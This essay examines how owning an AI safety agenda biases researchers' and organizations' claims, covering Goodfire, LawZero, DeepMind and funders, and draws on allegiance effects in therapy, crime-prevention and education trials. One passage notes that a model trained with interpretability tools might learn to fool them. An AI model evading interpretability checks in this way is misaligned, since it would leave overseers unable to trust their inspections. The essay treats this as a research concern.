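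Goodfire also makes a large claim about precision. It wants to be able to "specify exactly how AI behaves" and to reshape a model's behaviour quickly and precisely. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., June 2026), co-authored by Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, tested something close to this. The researchers trained a model on a popular dataset that teaches it to overuse bold type, dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables, and tried to stop it from learning these habits, one at a time. They could count the results with a simple text search.

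All the methods generally had strong side effects. Trying to suppress bold type, for example, tended to suppress the other habits too. Methods using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into many narrow features, were more selective but reduced the formatting less. If the tools can't yet separate bold type from tables, they are still some way from exact control.

The same experiments also gave good reasons to take the agenda seriously. Before the final stage of training, Bhalla and colleagues predicted fairly accurately which features the data would change most. They also found that the dataset was teaching models to comply with harmful requests. One of their methods made models refuse more of those requests without refusing more harmless ones, and the results were relatively consistent across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters.

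The experiments on formatting appeared four months after the fundraising announcement, so Goodfire can't be blamed for leaving them out. But in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay published the same day as the announcement, McGrath wrote that current techniques could shape relatively simple behaviours and that "the hardest problems remain unsolved". Goodfire also hedged in the announcement itself, calling its goal ambitious and saying it expected its research to give it "traction on critical parts" of a solution.

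McGrath also wrote that interpretability is "the key to intentional design". He had defined intentional design as the use of interpretability tools to shape training, so the claim is true more or less by definition, though it sounds like a claim about the whole of AI safety. In the same way, proof was necessary for Tegmark and Omohundro once they had asked for a guarantee.

Money may affect what an agenda contains as well as how its owners describe it. Some safety researchers want to reserve interpretability for checking a model after training, because a model trained with interpretability tools might learn to fool them. McGrath called this "a real tension". He suggested training with one set of tools and testing with another, but acknowledged that all the proposed solutions were still hypothetical. In the hallucination experiment, the probes kept working on the trained model. Goodfire may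 be right to find this encouraging, but it also has a commercial reason to do so, because it sells a platform for shaping models.

Comparing an organization's announcement with its technical papers is a rough way to measure presentation, because largely the same people are responsible for both. It is rough because papers are public too, and researchers who expect critical colleagues to read them may hedge more than they would in private. The comparison also doesn't measure judgement. Bengio could list every limitation of his proof and still think Scientist AI far more promising than an informed outsider does.

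### A company with several agendas

Google DeepMind has less reason to favour one method. In April 2025 it published a paper on technical AGI safety that described two lines of defence against misaligned AI. Better training and oversight should make the model trustworthy, and monitoring and access controls should limit the damage if it isn't. In this plan, interpretability mainly strengthens the other measures. Google pays for the work whichever method turns out best, so its researchers can call interpretability a supporting technique without losing funding.

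Even a developer with ten safety agendas has a stake in the view that companies can make advanced AI safe while they keep building it. DeepMind's plan assumes that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps, which would let researchers test their methods as they go. The whole portfolio depends on this assumption, which Soares would reject because he expects a sharp left turn.

In 2026 a safety researcher at a large AI company wrote that safety researchers' judgement in such companies is "extremely distorted". The researcher said this is partly because people are rewarded for work that is useful in products and have little incentive to think hard about how a method that works now might eventually fail. The researcher added that they trust what they can see much more than abstract arguments and overestimate the value of the company's private knowledge. As evidence, the researcher said that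 typical employees often underpredict both AI progress and alarming AI failures.

These pressures would make people too confident in whatever the company is already doing, but hardly any of the pressures favours one method over another. So a rating from a company with many agendas isn't necessarily neutral.

A reader responded by quoting Daniel Ellsberg, the American defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg warned that people who gain access to secret information soon stop listening to anyone without it, and take two or three years to learn how limited and unreliable it is. The researcher said that this matched their own experience, and that most employees of AI companies haven't been there that long.

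Other readers were more cautious. One pointed out that many people outside the companies had also mispredicted AI progress, and another asked for concrete examples. A third mostly agreed, but noted that company employees could make nearly the same accusation against the online forums where safety researchers gather, which would leave each side with only its prior beliefs. The researcher partly accepted this, writing that the forums have their own distortions "in kind of the opposite direction" and that the best policy is to spend time in both places and correct for both.

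Spending time with both company staff and forum regulars doesn't require averaging their views, and the researcher thought the forums were much closer to sane. Suppose company staff put the chance that current methods will be enough at 70% and forum regulars put it at 10%. The midpoint is 40%, but being the midpoint doesn't make it more likely to be right than 15%. One reader made this point about people in AI companies who like to place themselves in the middle, which anyone can do by choosing the two ends afterwards.

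The remarks are one insider's testimony, and nobody has measured the distortion. They are still some evidence, because the researcher was criticizing their own side.

### Who pays

Four kinds of funder support AI safety work: foundations and rich individuals, governments, investors, and the AI companies themselves. The companies rarely publish what they spend, but the other three are easy to see in the accounts of the two organizations above.

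LawZero began with about $30 million in donations, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). The named donors were the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn (an early Skype engineer), Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Canada is to pay C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The government money totals a little over US$200 million, far more than the initial donations.

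Before the $150 million, Goodfire raised a $50 million round, described in its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. One of the investors was Anthropic, an AI company with a large interpretability team of its own.

The same few funders recur. Two of LawZero's five named donors, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, are closely linked because Tallinn co-founded the institute. In 2023 the institute's president, Tegmark, had called provable safety the only path, so by funding LawZero the institute was supporting an approach other than his own. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, backs Schmidt Sciences and also invested in Goodfire. Open Philanthropy has long been the largest charitable funder of AI safety.

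With so few funders, one person's mistake can leave a good agenda without money. O'Brien and colleagues warn that without a ranking of research areas, funders may give to the most visible organizations and the prevailing ideas, crowding out less publicized work that would achieve more. If they're right, a strong brand attracts money partly because funders don't know what else to fund.

Having many funders creates a different bias, though. Suppose an agenda is worth 4 on a ten-point scale and funders' estimates are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 2. A single funder will rate it 4 on average. With ten independent funders, the highest rating will average 4 + 1.54 × 2, or about 7.1, and an organization may need only one of them to fund it. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the organization chooses the funder.

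Funders also bring their own aims. At its launch, LawZero said being a nonprofit would insulate it from market and government pressures. Fifteen months later, it had accepted far more money from two governments than from all its early donors. Ministers from those governments spoke of technological sovereignty and good jobs, and LawZero announced an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. An organization that has promised two governments a new kind of AI would find it awkward to report that guardrails trained by other people's methods work just as well, though none of this shows that anyone has interfered with the research.

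### One thesis or twenty-one areas

Some funders commit to an agenda before anyone applies. ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which began by backing verified gatekeepers. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) instead invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million, an average of $1.9 million per area. LawZero's government funding is about five times that $40 million.

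Spreading money thinly has drawbacks. The specialists O'Brien and colleagues surveyed rated eight sub-areas as highly important but unlikely to make much progress with an extra $10 million over two years. These were either security engineering or attempts to understand models deeply, including work on eliciting latent knowledge. If they're right, $1.9 million would achieve little in some of the most important areas, and a large investment in one approach could be a better use of money.

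The two designs also give applicants different reasons to exaggerate. Applicants to Safeguarded AI had reason to exaggerate the value of their own projects but not of verification in general, because arguing that verification is better than evaluations would have helped all their competitors equally. In the 21-area call, an interpretability team competed with theorists and with people who test models, so it had reason to exaggerate the value of interpretability as well as its own project. In a single-agenda programme, mainly the person who proposes the programme has reason to exaggerate the agenda.

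Once such a programme exists, though, nobody inside it gains by finding that its premise is wrong. Still, ARIA revised its original thesis in 2026, as described in the first section. It could do this fairly easily because it isn't named after verification and runs many unrelated programmes. LawZero would find it harder to give up Scientist AI, and Goodfire would find it harder still to give up interpretability.

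### When every applicant triples

Suppose every grant applicant claims three times its true chance of success, and the funder knows this and divides every claim by three. A team with a 10% chance claims 30%, and the funder correctly reads this as 10%. But if a team with the same chance honestly claims 10%, the funder reads it as 3.3%.

Suppose a funder assumes that teams triple their estimated chance of success, so it divides each claim by three and supports any project still above 5%. A team with a 6% chance claims 18% and gets funded, while a team with a better project that reports its chance honestly can get nothing. The honest team can't fix this by insisting on its honesty, since the others can insist too. It has to triple its own figure for the funder to estimate its chance correctly.

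A funder who knows that some applicants are honest can do a little better. Suppose a fifth of them are, and projects with a true chance of 10% are as common as projects with a true chance of 3.3%. A claim of 10% then comes from an honest team a fifth of the time and from an inflated 3.3% project otherwise, so the funder should read it as

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 3.3% ≈ 4.7%.

The honest team still misses the cut-off.

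Tripling also destroys information at the top of the scale. An organization whose project has a 40% chance can't claim 120%, so it claims 100%, as does one whose project has an 80% chance. The funder divides by three and rates both at 33%. Verbal claims have the same limit. Once every agenda is called "critical", an organization that really does have the most important one can make a stronger claim only by calling it the only path.

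Three things can break the pattern, and each works poorly for the largest claims.

A track record helps if the funder can compare earlier forecasts with what happened, but long shots reveal very little. Suppose two teams have each finished 20 projects, and both claimed a 10% chance of success for every project. The true chance was 10% for the honest team and 3.3% for the exaggerating team. The honest team has an 88% chance of at least one success, and the exaggerating team has a 49% chance, so even 20 finished projects might not tell them apart. A funder can learn more from five near-term milestones. If both teams claim a 60% chance of meeting each one, and the true chances are 60% and 20%, the honest team has a 91% chance of meeting at least two and the other has a 26% chance. A claim that an approach is sufficient is less informative than either, because nobody can check it until advanced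 AI exists.

Applicants have more reason not to exaggerate if they expect to apply to the same funder again. Suppose exaggeration raises a team's chance of a grant from 50% to 80%, but a funder who catches the team will refuse it from then on. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the team gains an average of 0.3 of a grant now and loses an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of a grant for each later round it would have entered. It therefore gains overall if there is one later round and loses if there are two. But if the chance of being caught is only 5%, as it might be for a claim about superintelligence, the team loses overall only if there are more than 12 later rounds, and few grant programmes or ministers last that long.

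A funder with its own expertise can judge a project directly and give the applicant's figure little weight. Anthropic's researchers could tell a good interpretability result from a bad one, so Anthropic's investment in Goodfire is better evidence about the technology than a general investment firm's. But they could also share Goodfire's bias, because Anthropic's own interpretability team owns the same agenda. Li's grant reviewers had the same knowledge and bias.

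Most funders are less able to correct for exaggeration than the one in the example. Few know that they should divide applicants' claims by three, and applicants don't all exaggerate equally. If a funder divides every claim by three, an applicant who exaggerates fivefold will still look better than an equally good one who exaggerates twofold.

### Institutions that need their own work to matter

One commenter under Soares's 2022 review thought the whole field found it hard to build institutions "that are not premised on the quality or tractability of their own work". In their view, alignment research had made very little progress in several years, even as it attracted talent, money and prestige and researchers kept reporting unprecedented progress. They argued that the field was producing experts who were almost bound to believe in their own work, partly because their salaries depended on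 it. They considered it quite plausible that technical alignment research wasn't particularly valuable.

That claim is hard to test, because an expert class would also be confident if the work were going well. Some institutions have a stake in the opposite conclusion. For example, a group that campaigns to halt AI development may depend on the premise that alignment research will fail. The comment is more persuasive as a point about missing institutions. If every organization in a field depends on the success of its own method, nobody has the job of saying that a method should get less money. The worry also applies more to Goodfire, whose whole business is interpretability, than to a university that employs one interpretability researcher among hundreds of other scientists.

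A specialist might fairly reply that an organization can focus on one method without deceiving anyone. Organizations get good at difficult things by concentrating on them, and they have to tell people what they do. A company that makes smoke alarms needn't mention sprinklers in every advertisement, because customers already know that alarms don't put out fires. On this view, each specialist should make the best honest case for one method, and someone else should put the cases together, as *AI Safety* does when it includes Scientist AI as one of several layers.

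This is a good defence of focused names and focused research, and it covers most of what LawZero and Goodfire have published. It works less well for claims about safety as a whole, because a minister or a new graduate may not have the rough sense of a Predictor's limits that buyers have of a smoke alarm's. People who assess safety as a whole also have smaller audiences than people who raise $150 million.

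The defence would be stronger if specialists stated the main thing their central claim doesn't cover alongside the claim itself. LawZero could have written that its proof concerns AI systems that develop goals of their own and doesn't cover people who misuse them. Its brand would have stayed just as focused. Goodfire hedged its claims and still raised a great deal of money, though nobody knows whether it would have raised more without the hedges.

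## What happens when developers test their own methods

People who invent therapies, school programmes and crime-prevention schemes often run trials of their own methods, and other people sometimes test the same methods. Comparing the two sets of results shows how ownership affects the evidence, which survey ratings and funding announcements can't show. None of these fields closely resembles AI safety, but their trials measure outcomes such as symptoms, test scores and reconvictions.

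### How to score a researcher's preference

In psychology, *allegiance* is a researcher's belief that one therapy is better than the alternatives. The *allegiance effect* is the association between this belief and better results for the preferred therapy in the researcher's own studies. In a drug trial, identical-looking pills can keep doctors and patients from knowing who got the drug, but therapists always know which therapy they are giving, so they can easily pick up a researcher's enthusiasm for it.

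Few researchers declare a preference for a treatment they are testing. *Allegiance effects in cognitive processing therapy (CPT) for posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Maddox and Berle, 2024) cites a count of 1,198 randomized trials in which 793 showed signs of allegiance and only 25 disclosed it. Anyone studying the effect therefore has to infer allegiance, usually from the published paper.

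For *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (2015), Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues had two people read each trial's introduction, methods and reference list, without looking at the results, and score it for allegiance from 0 to 5. A trial scored 5 if an author had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists, and 4 if an author had only developed it. Weaker signs of allegiance, such as training therapists in somebody else's method, scored 1 to 3.

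Maddox and Berle used a seven-item checklist that can also detect bias against a therapy. A therapy gains a point if an author developed or advocates it, and another if that author supervised the therapists. It gains further points if its therapists got more training or more time with patients than the other therapists did. It loses a point if its supervisor isn't a recognized expert, if someone removed important parts of its manual, or if the trial's rules stopped therapists from responding as they normally would. The scorers rate both therapies in a trial and subtract one total from the other.

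Most of these items describe how fairly the researchers treated the two therapies, and only the one about authorship comes close to describing what they believed. A researcher with no preference who had a better trainer for one therapy would still get a high score. Researchers also often write the introduction after seeing the results, so the enthusiasm in a paper may come from a good result instead of causing it. Maddox and Berle report that a 1985 study checked this by scoring the same researchers' earlier publications and found no significant difference.

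### Large effects, small effects and none

A 1999 analysis attributed 69% of the variation in outcomes between therapies to the researchers' allegiance. Later estimates were much lower. In *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (2013), Munder, Brütsch and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome.

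Allegiance accounts for about 7% of the variation in how well the therapy did (the square of the correlation), which is enough to matter when someone is choosing between similar therapies. If you split the studies in half by allegiance and again by how well the therapy did, about 58% of the high-allegiance studies would be in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if there were no association. This assumes both measures follow a normal distribution.

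Dragioti and colleagues instead examined 240 trials, from 30 meta-analyses, that compared a therapy with a control such as a waiting list or usual care. For each meta-analysis, they calculated one odds ratio for the trials with allegiance and another for the trials without allegiance, then divided the first by the second. An odds ratio here is the odds of a good outcome with the therapy divided by the odds without it. The average result of dividing the two ratios was 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.66.

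Suppose that 40% of untreated patients recover, and that trials without allegiance find an odds ratio of 2. Those trials would report that 57% of treated patients recover. Trials with allegiance would find an odds ratio of 2.62 and report that 64% recover.

The average hides a lot of variety:

| Trials compared with those showing no allegiance | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
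| All trials with allegiance | 1.31 | 1.03–1.66 |
| Author developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15–4.99 |
| Author developed the therapy only | 1.36 | 1.07–1.72 |
| Weaker signs of allegiance | 0.64 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 | 0.85–1.34 |
| Supportive therapy or counselling | 1.44 | 1.01–2.05 |
| Researchers checked treatment integrity | 0.99 | 0.62–1.56 |
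| Researchers didn't check it | 1.54 | 1.01–2.35 |

The effect grows with the degree of ownership, as we would expect if ownership is what matters. In the example above, the developer who also trained the therapists would report a recovery rate of 76%. But the estimate for this group is based on only six comparisons, and its interval ranges from almost no effect to a fivefold one.

The direction isn't consistent either. Allegiance was associated with larger effects in 18 of the 30 meta-analyses and smaller effects in 12. A fair coin tossed 30 times comes up heads at least 18 times about 18% of the time, so the evidence for an effect comes mostly from a few large differences.

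Dragioti and colleagues also dropped nine meta-analyses because every trial in them showed allegiance, leaving no independent trials for comparison. If the therapies that attract the strongest allegiance are also the ones that only their proponents test, the 1.31 estimate could be too low. It could also be too high, since nobody knows what independent trials of the therapies in those nine meta-analyses would have found.

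Cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on patients' patterns of thought and behaviour, is the main exception. Its ratio of 1.07 was not statistically significant. One explanation is the therapy's age. According to Maddox and Berle, a re-analysis of trials of cognitive therapy for depression found that allegiance predicted about half of the variation in outcomes in studies from before 1987, but had no strong effect in later ones. By then many people who hadn't invented the therapy were testing it, whereas most AI safety agendas are at a much earlier stage.

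The other exception is *treatment integrity*, meaning how closely the therapists followed the therapy as designed. Researchers can check this, for example by listening to recordings of the sessions. Where they had checked, the allegiance effect disappeared. The two intervals in the table overlap widely, but in a separate analysis Dragioti and colleagues also found that only integrity checks significantly explained why results differed.

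Maddox and Berle found no significant effect of allegiance in their own review of 20 trials of cognitive processing therapy, a structured treatment for post-traumatic stress. They concluded there is no evidence at present that allegiance has unduly influenced this research. This is accurate, but the test was weak because hardly any of the trials had high allegiance scores. In the 17 trials that compared the therapy with another active treatment, its allegiance score averaged only 0.88 points higher than the other treatment's.

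The therapy's average advantage in those 17 trials was 0.25 standard deviations, and each extra point of allegiance was associated with an extra 0.07. Multiplying 0.07 by 0.88 gives 0.06, so allegiance would account for about a quarter of the advantage. At the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.19 per point, it would account for two-thirds. The lower end is below zero, so the data are compatible with both no allegiance effect and quite a large one.

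Experiments on allegiance itself are rare. Maddox and Berle describe a 2011 trial run at two sites whose researchers identified with different therapies. Patients did equally well at both sites. It was a single trial, but it shows that researchers can favor different therapies and still get the same results.

### Crime prevention and schools

Criminologists have found a stronger pattern. In 2005, two criminologists reviewed 50 meta-analyses of crime-reduction programmes and found 12 that had tested whether the evaluator's influence over the programme affected the results. Eleven of the 12 reported larger effects when the evaluator was influential or involved. The 12 findings are not fully independent, because meta-analyses on similar subjects often include the same trials.

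The two criminologists then combined 300 randomized trials of programmes aimed at individuals. Evaluators with a great deal of influence over the treatment consistently reported substantially larger effects than other evaluators did. Olds (2009, *In Support of Disciplined Passion*) summarized the finding by saying that developers who tested their own programmes reported large effects on reoffending, while independent evaluators reported none.

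Such comparisons can mislead because developers and independent evaluators may be testing different programmes, and the developers' programmes may be better. Education researchers have dealt with this by comparing trials of the same programme.

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of research on school programmes. A working version of the paper covered roughly 170 reading and mathematics studies going back to 1984, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. Wolf and colleagues counted a study as the developer's if the developer had carried it out or paid for it. Within the same programme, the developers' studies found average effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies.

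Developers have a clear motive to get good results, which help them sell their programmes. Federal law requires struggling schools to choose rigorously tested programmes if they want certain improvement funds.

Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers were more likely to withhold disappointing results. A developer who commissioned a study can choose not to release the report, while an independent researcher usually has to report to a government or a foundation, whatever the result.

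Withholding unfavourable results could produce the whole difference even if every trial was run honestly. Suppose a programme raises test scores by 0.15 standard deviations, and trial results vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the developer publishes only results above 0.05, about 31% of the trials go unpublished, and the rest average 0.25, which is 1.7 times the true effect. These numbers are invented, but this much variation is not unusual for small trials.

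Developers can also choose a favourable test. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reports that, across 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes, effects were about twice as large on measures made by the experimenters as on independent ones. A programme that teaches 50 unusual words will look very effective on a test of those words, especially if the other pupils have never seen them.

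Wolf later examined this in the clearinghouse's data and found that measures made by people with a potential stake in the programme gave larger effects than independent measures. Neither study quality nor delivery quality explained the difference. The two kinds of measure overlapped only slightly in what they measured, so a developer's result can be accurate for the developer's own test while a school can learn little from it about how its pupils will do in their exam.

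Some of the inflation has causes other than ownership. In the same comparison of 645 studies, effects were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, and about twice as large in published articles as in unpublished reports. Developers' trials may often be small, and anyone who compared them with large independent trials would attribute some of the effect of size to ownership. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for features of the studies and programmes that could affect the results, so their figure of 1.7 is more trustworthy than a raw comparison.

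### Biased analysis or better delivery

Criminologists have named two possible reasons why developers get better results than outsiders. On the *cynical view*, developers bias the research in their programme's favour, whether or not they realize it, so the developers' figure is wrong. On the *high fidelity view*, developers deliver the programme properly and outsiders don't, so the developers' figure is right, but only for programmes they run themselves.

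Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, argued that researchers could not yet reject the cynical view, which is that bias inflates the results when developers test their own programmes. He gave four examples of programmes that had done well in their developers' trials and badly in independent ones, including Triple P, which teaches parenting skills, and Project ALERT, a school programme against drug use. He also stressed that many programmes had passed independent tests.

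One of his cases, Reconnecting Youth, is hard to reconcile with the high fidelity view. Independent evaluators found that this group programme for teenagers at risk of drug use increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more closely. If poor delivery had caused the bad results, following the programme more closely should have improved them.

Olds replied as the developer of the Nurse–Family Partnership, in which nurses visit low-income mothers during pregnancy and the child's first years. He accepted that self-interest influences science, but thought Eisner had paid too little attention to how hard it is to run a programme well in a new place. He cited a review of more than 500 studies, which found effects two to three times as large in well-run programmes as in badly run ones. Differences in delivery could therefore easily produce a gap as large as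 the 1.7 in education.

He also gave other explanations for Eisner's cases. The original study of Reconnecting Youth was badly flawed because more people had refused to take part in the programme group than in the comparison group. This explanation defends developers in general but does little to defend those who developed Reconnecting Youth. In the independent trial of Project ALERT, adults and teenagers from outside the schools ran the lessons, whereas teachers had run them in the original. The independent evaluators later found benefits in groups whose leaders were conscientious, sociable and confident. This fits the high fidelity view, though evaluators who divide up a failed trial afterwards can often find some group in which the programme worked.

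Olds's strongest point was that an independent trial held too early, while a programme is unfinished, may find no effect and end work on an idea that another few years would have rescued. But a developer can always say that the programme isn't ready. Olds started his first trial in 1977. By 2009 the partnership operated in 350 American counties, and he agreed that an independent American evaluation was important but said the question was when to do it.

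Two other criminologists objected that Eisner had looked for bias in only one direction. They argued that independent evaluators may want a programme to fail, because debunking something popular gets attention. Their example was a famous 1970s experiment in Kansas City, from which independent evaluators concluded that police patrols didn't affect crime. The experiment covered only 15 patrol areas, too few to detect even a substantial change in robbery. A later trial with 110 locations found that patrols did affect crime.

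They also offered their own work as a counterexample, because they had found less benefit from their programme than independent evaluators had. They had designed or directed 12 trials of restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims. They analysed the four Australian trials themselves and found an average effect of exactly zero on reconvictions. Independent evaluators analysed the other eight, one in the United States and seven in Britain, and found a small but clear reduction.

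This shows that a developer effect isn't inevitable, but little more, because the trials differed in other ways. In Australia the police often used the meetings in place of prosecution, and turnover among police leaders disrupted the work. In Britain the meetings were mostly added to the normal process, and delivery was more stable.

The two criminologists weren't sure whether they counted as developers in Australia, where they had trained the police while calling themselves independent evaluators. In Britain, the independent evaluator added a measure the developers had suggested, the number of reconvictions rather than the share of offenders reconvicted. That measure produced the headline result, 27% fewer reconvictions. It may well be the better measure, but the result was not wholly independent of the developers.

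People disagree about who counts as independent in other cases too. One review of Triple P found that people affiliated with the programme had written 32 of the 33 eligible studies. The programme's defenders replied that 43% of 140 studies had no author from the University of Queensland, where the programme is based. Both counts could be correct, since the reviewers and defenders used different sets of studies and defined affiliation differently.

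Separating the two views requires varying who delivers a programme and who analyses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has an effect of 0.40 when the developer does both jobs and 0.15 when outsiders do both. If outsiders analyse a version that the developer delivers and find 0.30, then better delivery accounts for 0.15 of the gap and biased analysis for 0.10. The British trials of restorative justice came close to this arrangement. The developers ran the meetings, and other people analysed the results and found a benefit, which suggests that good delivery can produce a real effect.

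The allegiance effect disappeared in therapy trials that checked integrity, which also suggests that developers get better results because their therapists follow the method more closely. If so, making sure that everyone follows it should remove the difference. Dragioti and colleagues considered this explanation but still concluded that allegiance probably acts as a bias when nobody checks. Their data can't show which explanation is right, because researchers who check integrity may also be more careful about everything else.

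In education, the evidence fits the cynical view better. Leaving unfavourable reports unpublished and using tests that favour the programme would both inflate a developer's results without improving anyone's reading. Neither requires fraud, and a developer could sincerely think the programme's own test is the right one.

### When the therapies are equally good

Another possible explanation is that researchers prefer a therapy because it works better. Their allegiance would then be a sign of good judgement, formed in response to the results rather than shaping them.

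Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments*, tested whether allegiance merely follows the better therapy. They looked only at comparisons between different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress, which they took to be equally effective. If allegiance merely followed the better therapy, it should not have predicted outcomes in these comparisons. Across 29 comparisons from 20 studies, it still explained 12% of the variation in outcomes.

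This is good evidence against the idea that allegiance is *only* a sign of good judgement. But the results of the comparisons didn't vary much, so 12% of that variation is a small amount. If the results had a standard deviation of 0.20, for example, a typical difference in allegiance would shift a result by about 0.07. Two therapies can also be equally good on average while one suits a particular clinic better, and a researcher there might know that.

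The test doesn't distinguish between the cynical and high fidelity views either. A researcher who prefers one of two equally good therapies may give its therapists better training, and their patients would really recover faster. They would have recovered just as fast with the other therapy if its therapists had received the same training. A health service that switched to the preferred therapy because of that trial would gain nothing.

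*Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011) examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress and found that the association between researchers' allegiance and outcome was stronger where the methods were weaker. The conceptual quality of the treatments explained part of the association, which suggests that researchers sometimes compared the therapy they favoured with a poor version of its rival.

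### Believers in allegiance find more of it

Researchers can be attached to a hypothesis about bias, just as they can be to a therapy. In their overview of 30 meta-analyses, Munder and colleagues also checked whether the writers of each one favoured the hypothesis that allegiance biases results. Those who favoured it found a stronger association between allegiance and results.

All the explanations for the allegiance effect in therapy apply here too. Believers may score ambiguous papers in favour of their hypothesis, or they may have become believers because they found a strong association. They may also be better at detecting allegiance, which would be the high fidelity view again. Munder's team is not neutral, since its 2012 paper concluded that allegiance should count as a cause of biased results.

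The average of 0.262 may therefore be too high. It combines believers and doubters, and a reader who thinks the believers exaggerate has reason to prefer the doubters' lower figure. Wolf and colleagues' comparison is less prone to this problem because finding out who paid for a study is much easier than scoring how an author feels about a therapy.

### From trials to forecasts

None of these studies tested anything like the claim that a method would be sufficient. A therapy trial measures how much patients improve compared with a control group. Someone who says that interpretability would make advanced AI safe enough is forecasting how a method will perform on systems that don't exist yet. That forecast has no control group, and there may be no result for many years.

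This suggests that ownership should distort such forecasts more than it distorts trials. Randomization, standard outcome measures and integrity checks limit how far a researcher's preference can move a result, and a forecast has none of them. The therapy research gives some support for this, since the allegiance effect was larger where methods were weak and vanished where researchers had checked integrity. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning also predicts more distortion where the evidence is more ambiguous.

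Therapy trials are a limited guide to forecasts because most of the known ways that ownership inflates results depend on running a trial. A developer can train one group of therapists better, choose a weak comparison treatment, write a favourable test or leave a bad result unpublished. Someone making a forecast does none of these things, so the lack of a trial's safeguards matters less. A forecast still depends on the owner's judgement about the future, but these studies didn't ask developers for forecasts. Students' predictions about their own deadlines are closer to that kind of judgement than any therapy trial is.

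Extending the trend from weak trials to no trial at all is also risky. Dragioti and colleagues divided their trials by overall quality and found no such trend. The ratio was 1.54 in high-quality trials and 0.53 in low-quality ones, and neither was statistically significant. So the pattern depends on which aspect of quality researchers measure.

There is also no obvious way to apply these numbers to an owner's estimate. If an owner gives a lever a 60% chance of being sufficient, dividing by the 1.7 from education gives 35%, while dividing the odds by the 1.31 from psychotherapy gives 53%. Neither calculation is justified, because both figures compare the sizes of effects in trials, not the probabilities that a plan will work.

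The results apply much better to claims about what a safety method has already done. An interpretability team that tests its tool on a benchmark it designed is in nearly the same position as a company that writes the reading test for its own reading programme. Readers can ask whether the tool also does well on someone else's benchmark, and how many experiments the team left unpublished.

The high fidelity view is kinder to inventors, but it matters here too. Suppose a training method makes models safer whenever its inventors apply it, but does little when other companies follow the published instructions. The inventors' results would be honest and correct. But to be sufficient, the method has to work at every company that builds dangerous systems, and its inventors can work at only a few of them.

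## Owners who lowered their estimates

Some of the most damaging doubts about AI safety agendas have come from people who helped build them, and a sociologist noticed something similar in another technology decades ago. If owning an agenda simply made people overconfident, inventors would be the surest of a method, their colleagues slightly less sure, and strangers the most doubtful.

### The certainty trough

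Donald MacKenzie studied the people who designed, commissioned and opposed nuclear missile guidance systems. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he argued that the people who produce the knowledge about a technology are often quite uncertain about it. People one step away, who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results, are much more certain. Uncertainty rises again among people who distrust the whole programme or favour a rival. The dip in uncertainty in the middle group is the *certainty trough*. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), MacKenzie wrote that several pieces of research pointed to this pattern, though he offered it only as a rough scheme.

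The dip could arise because an engineer who tests a gyroscope knows which readings the team threw out and why, while an officer who looks up the missile's accuracy in a manual sees only one number.

In AI safety, the producers are the researchers who run the experiments, and the committed users include executives, funders, policy advisers and students who have just joined. Many of these users also count as owners because the public identifies them with the agenda. Suppose 20 researchers rate their agenda 5 out of 10 and 80 of its supporters rate it 8. The owners' average is then 7.4, which is 2.4 points higher than the rating of an outsider who gives it a 5, even though the researchers gave it a 5 too.

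The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's scheme in 2005, after interviewing climate modellers and spending time among them. The scheme assumes that producers are the best judges of their work's accuracy. Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes worse at spotting their models' shortcomings than some of the scientists who used them. She also found it hard to say who was a producer, since several groups contribute to a climate model and a person can build one part while taking the rest on trust. She said that people who work with any theoretical framework can lose their scepticism about it.

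*Credulous Modellers and Suspicious Experimentalists?* (Sundberg, 2006) describes how producers can miss such flaws. At Stockholm University's meteorology department, some researchers built simulations, others took measurements, and very few did both. One modeller told Sundberg that a single dataset the model couldn't handle was enough to rule it out. In practice, modellers kept models that failed to match observations. They were more likely to complain that the field campaigns had measured the wrong things, or to say that rebuilding the model to suit the data would take too long.

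People who work closely with a method have a chance to find its flaws, but they also have to run tests it could fail and accept any failures. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability did this in 2025.

### An early critic of interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie attacked the interpretability agenda in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He began by answering Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Segerie was an outsider but knew the field. He said interpretability was *no longer* a priority for him and thanked Nanda, among others, for comments on his draft.

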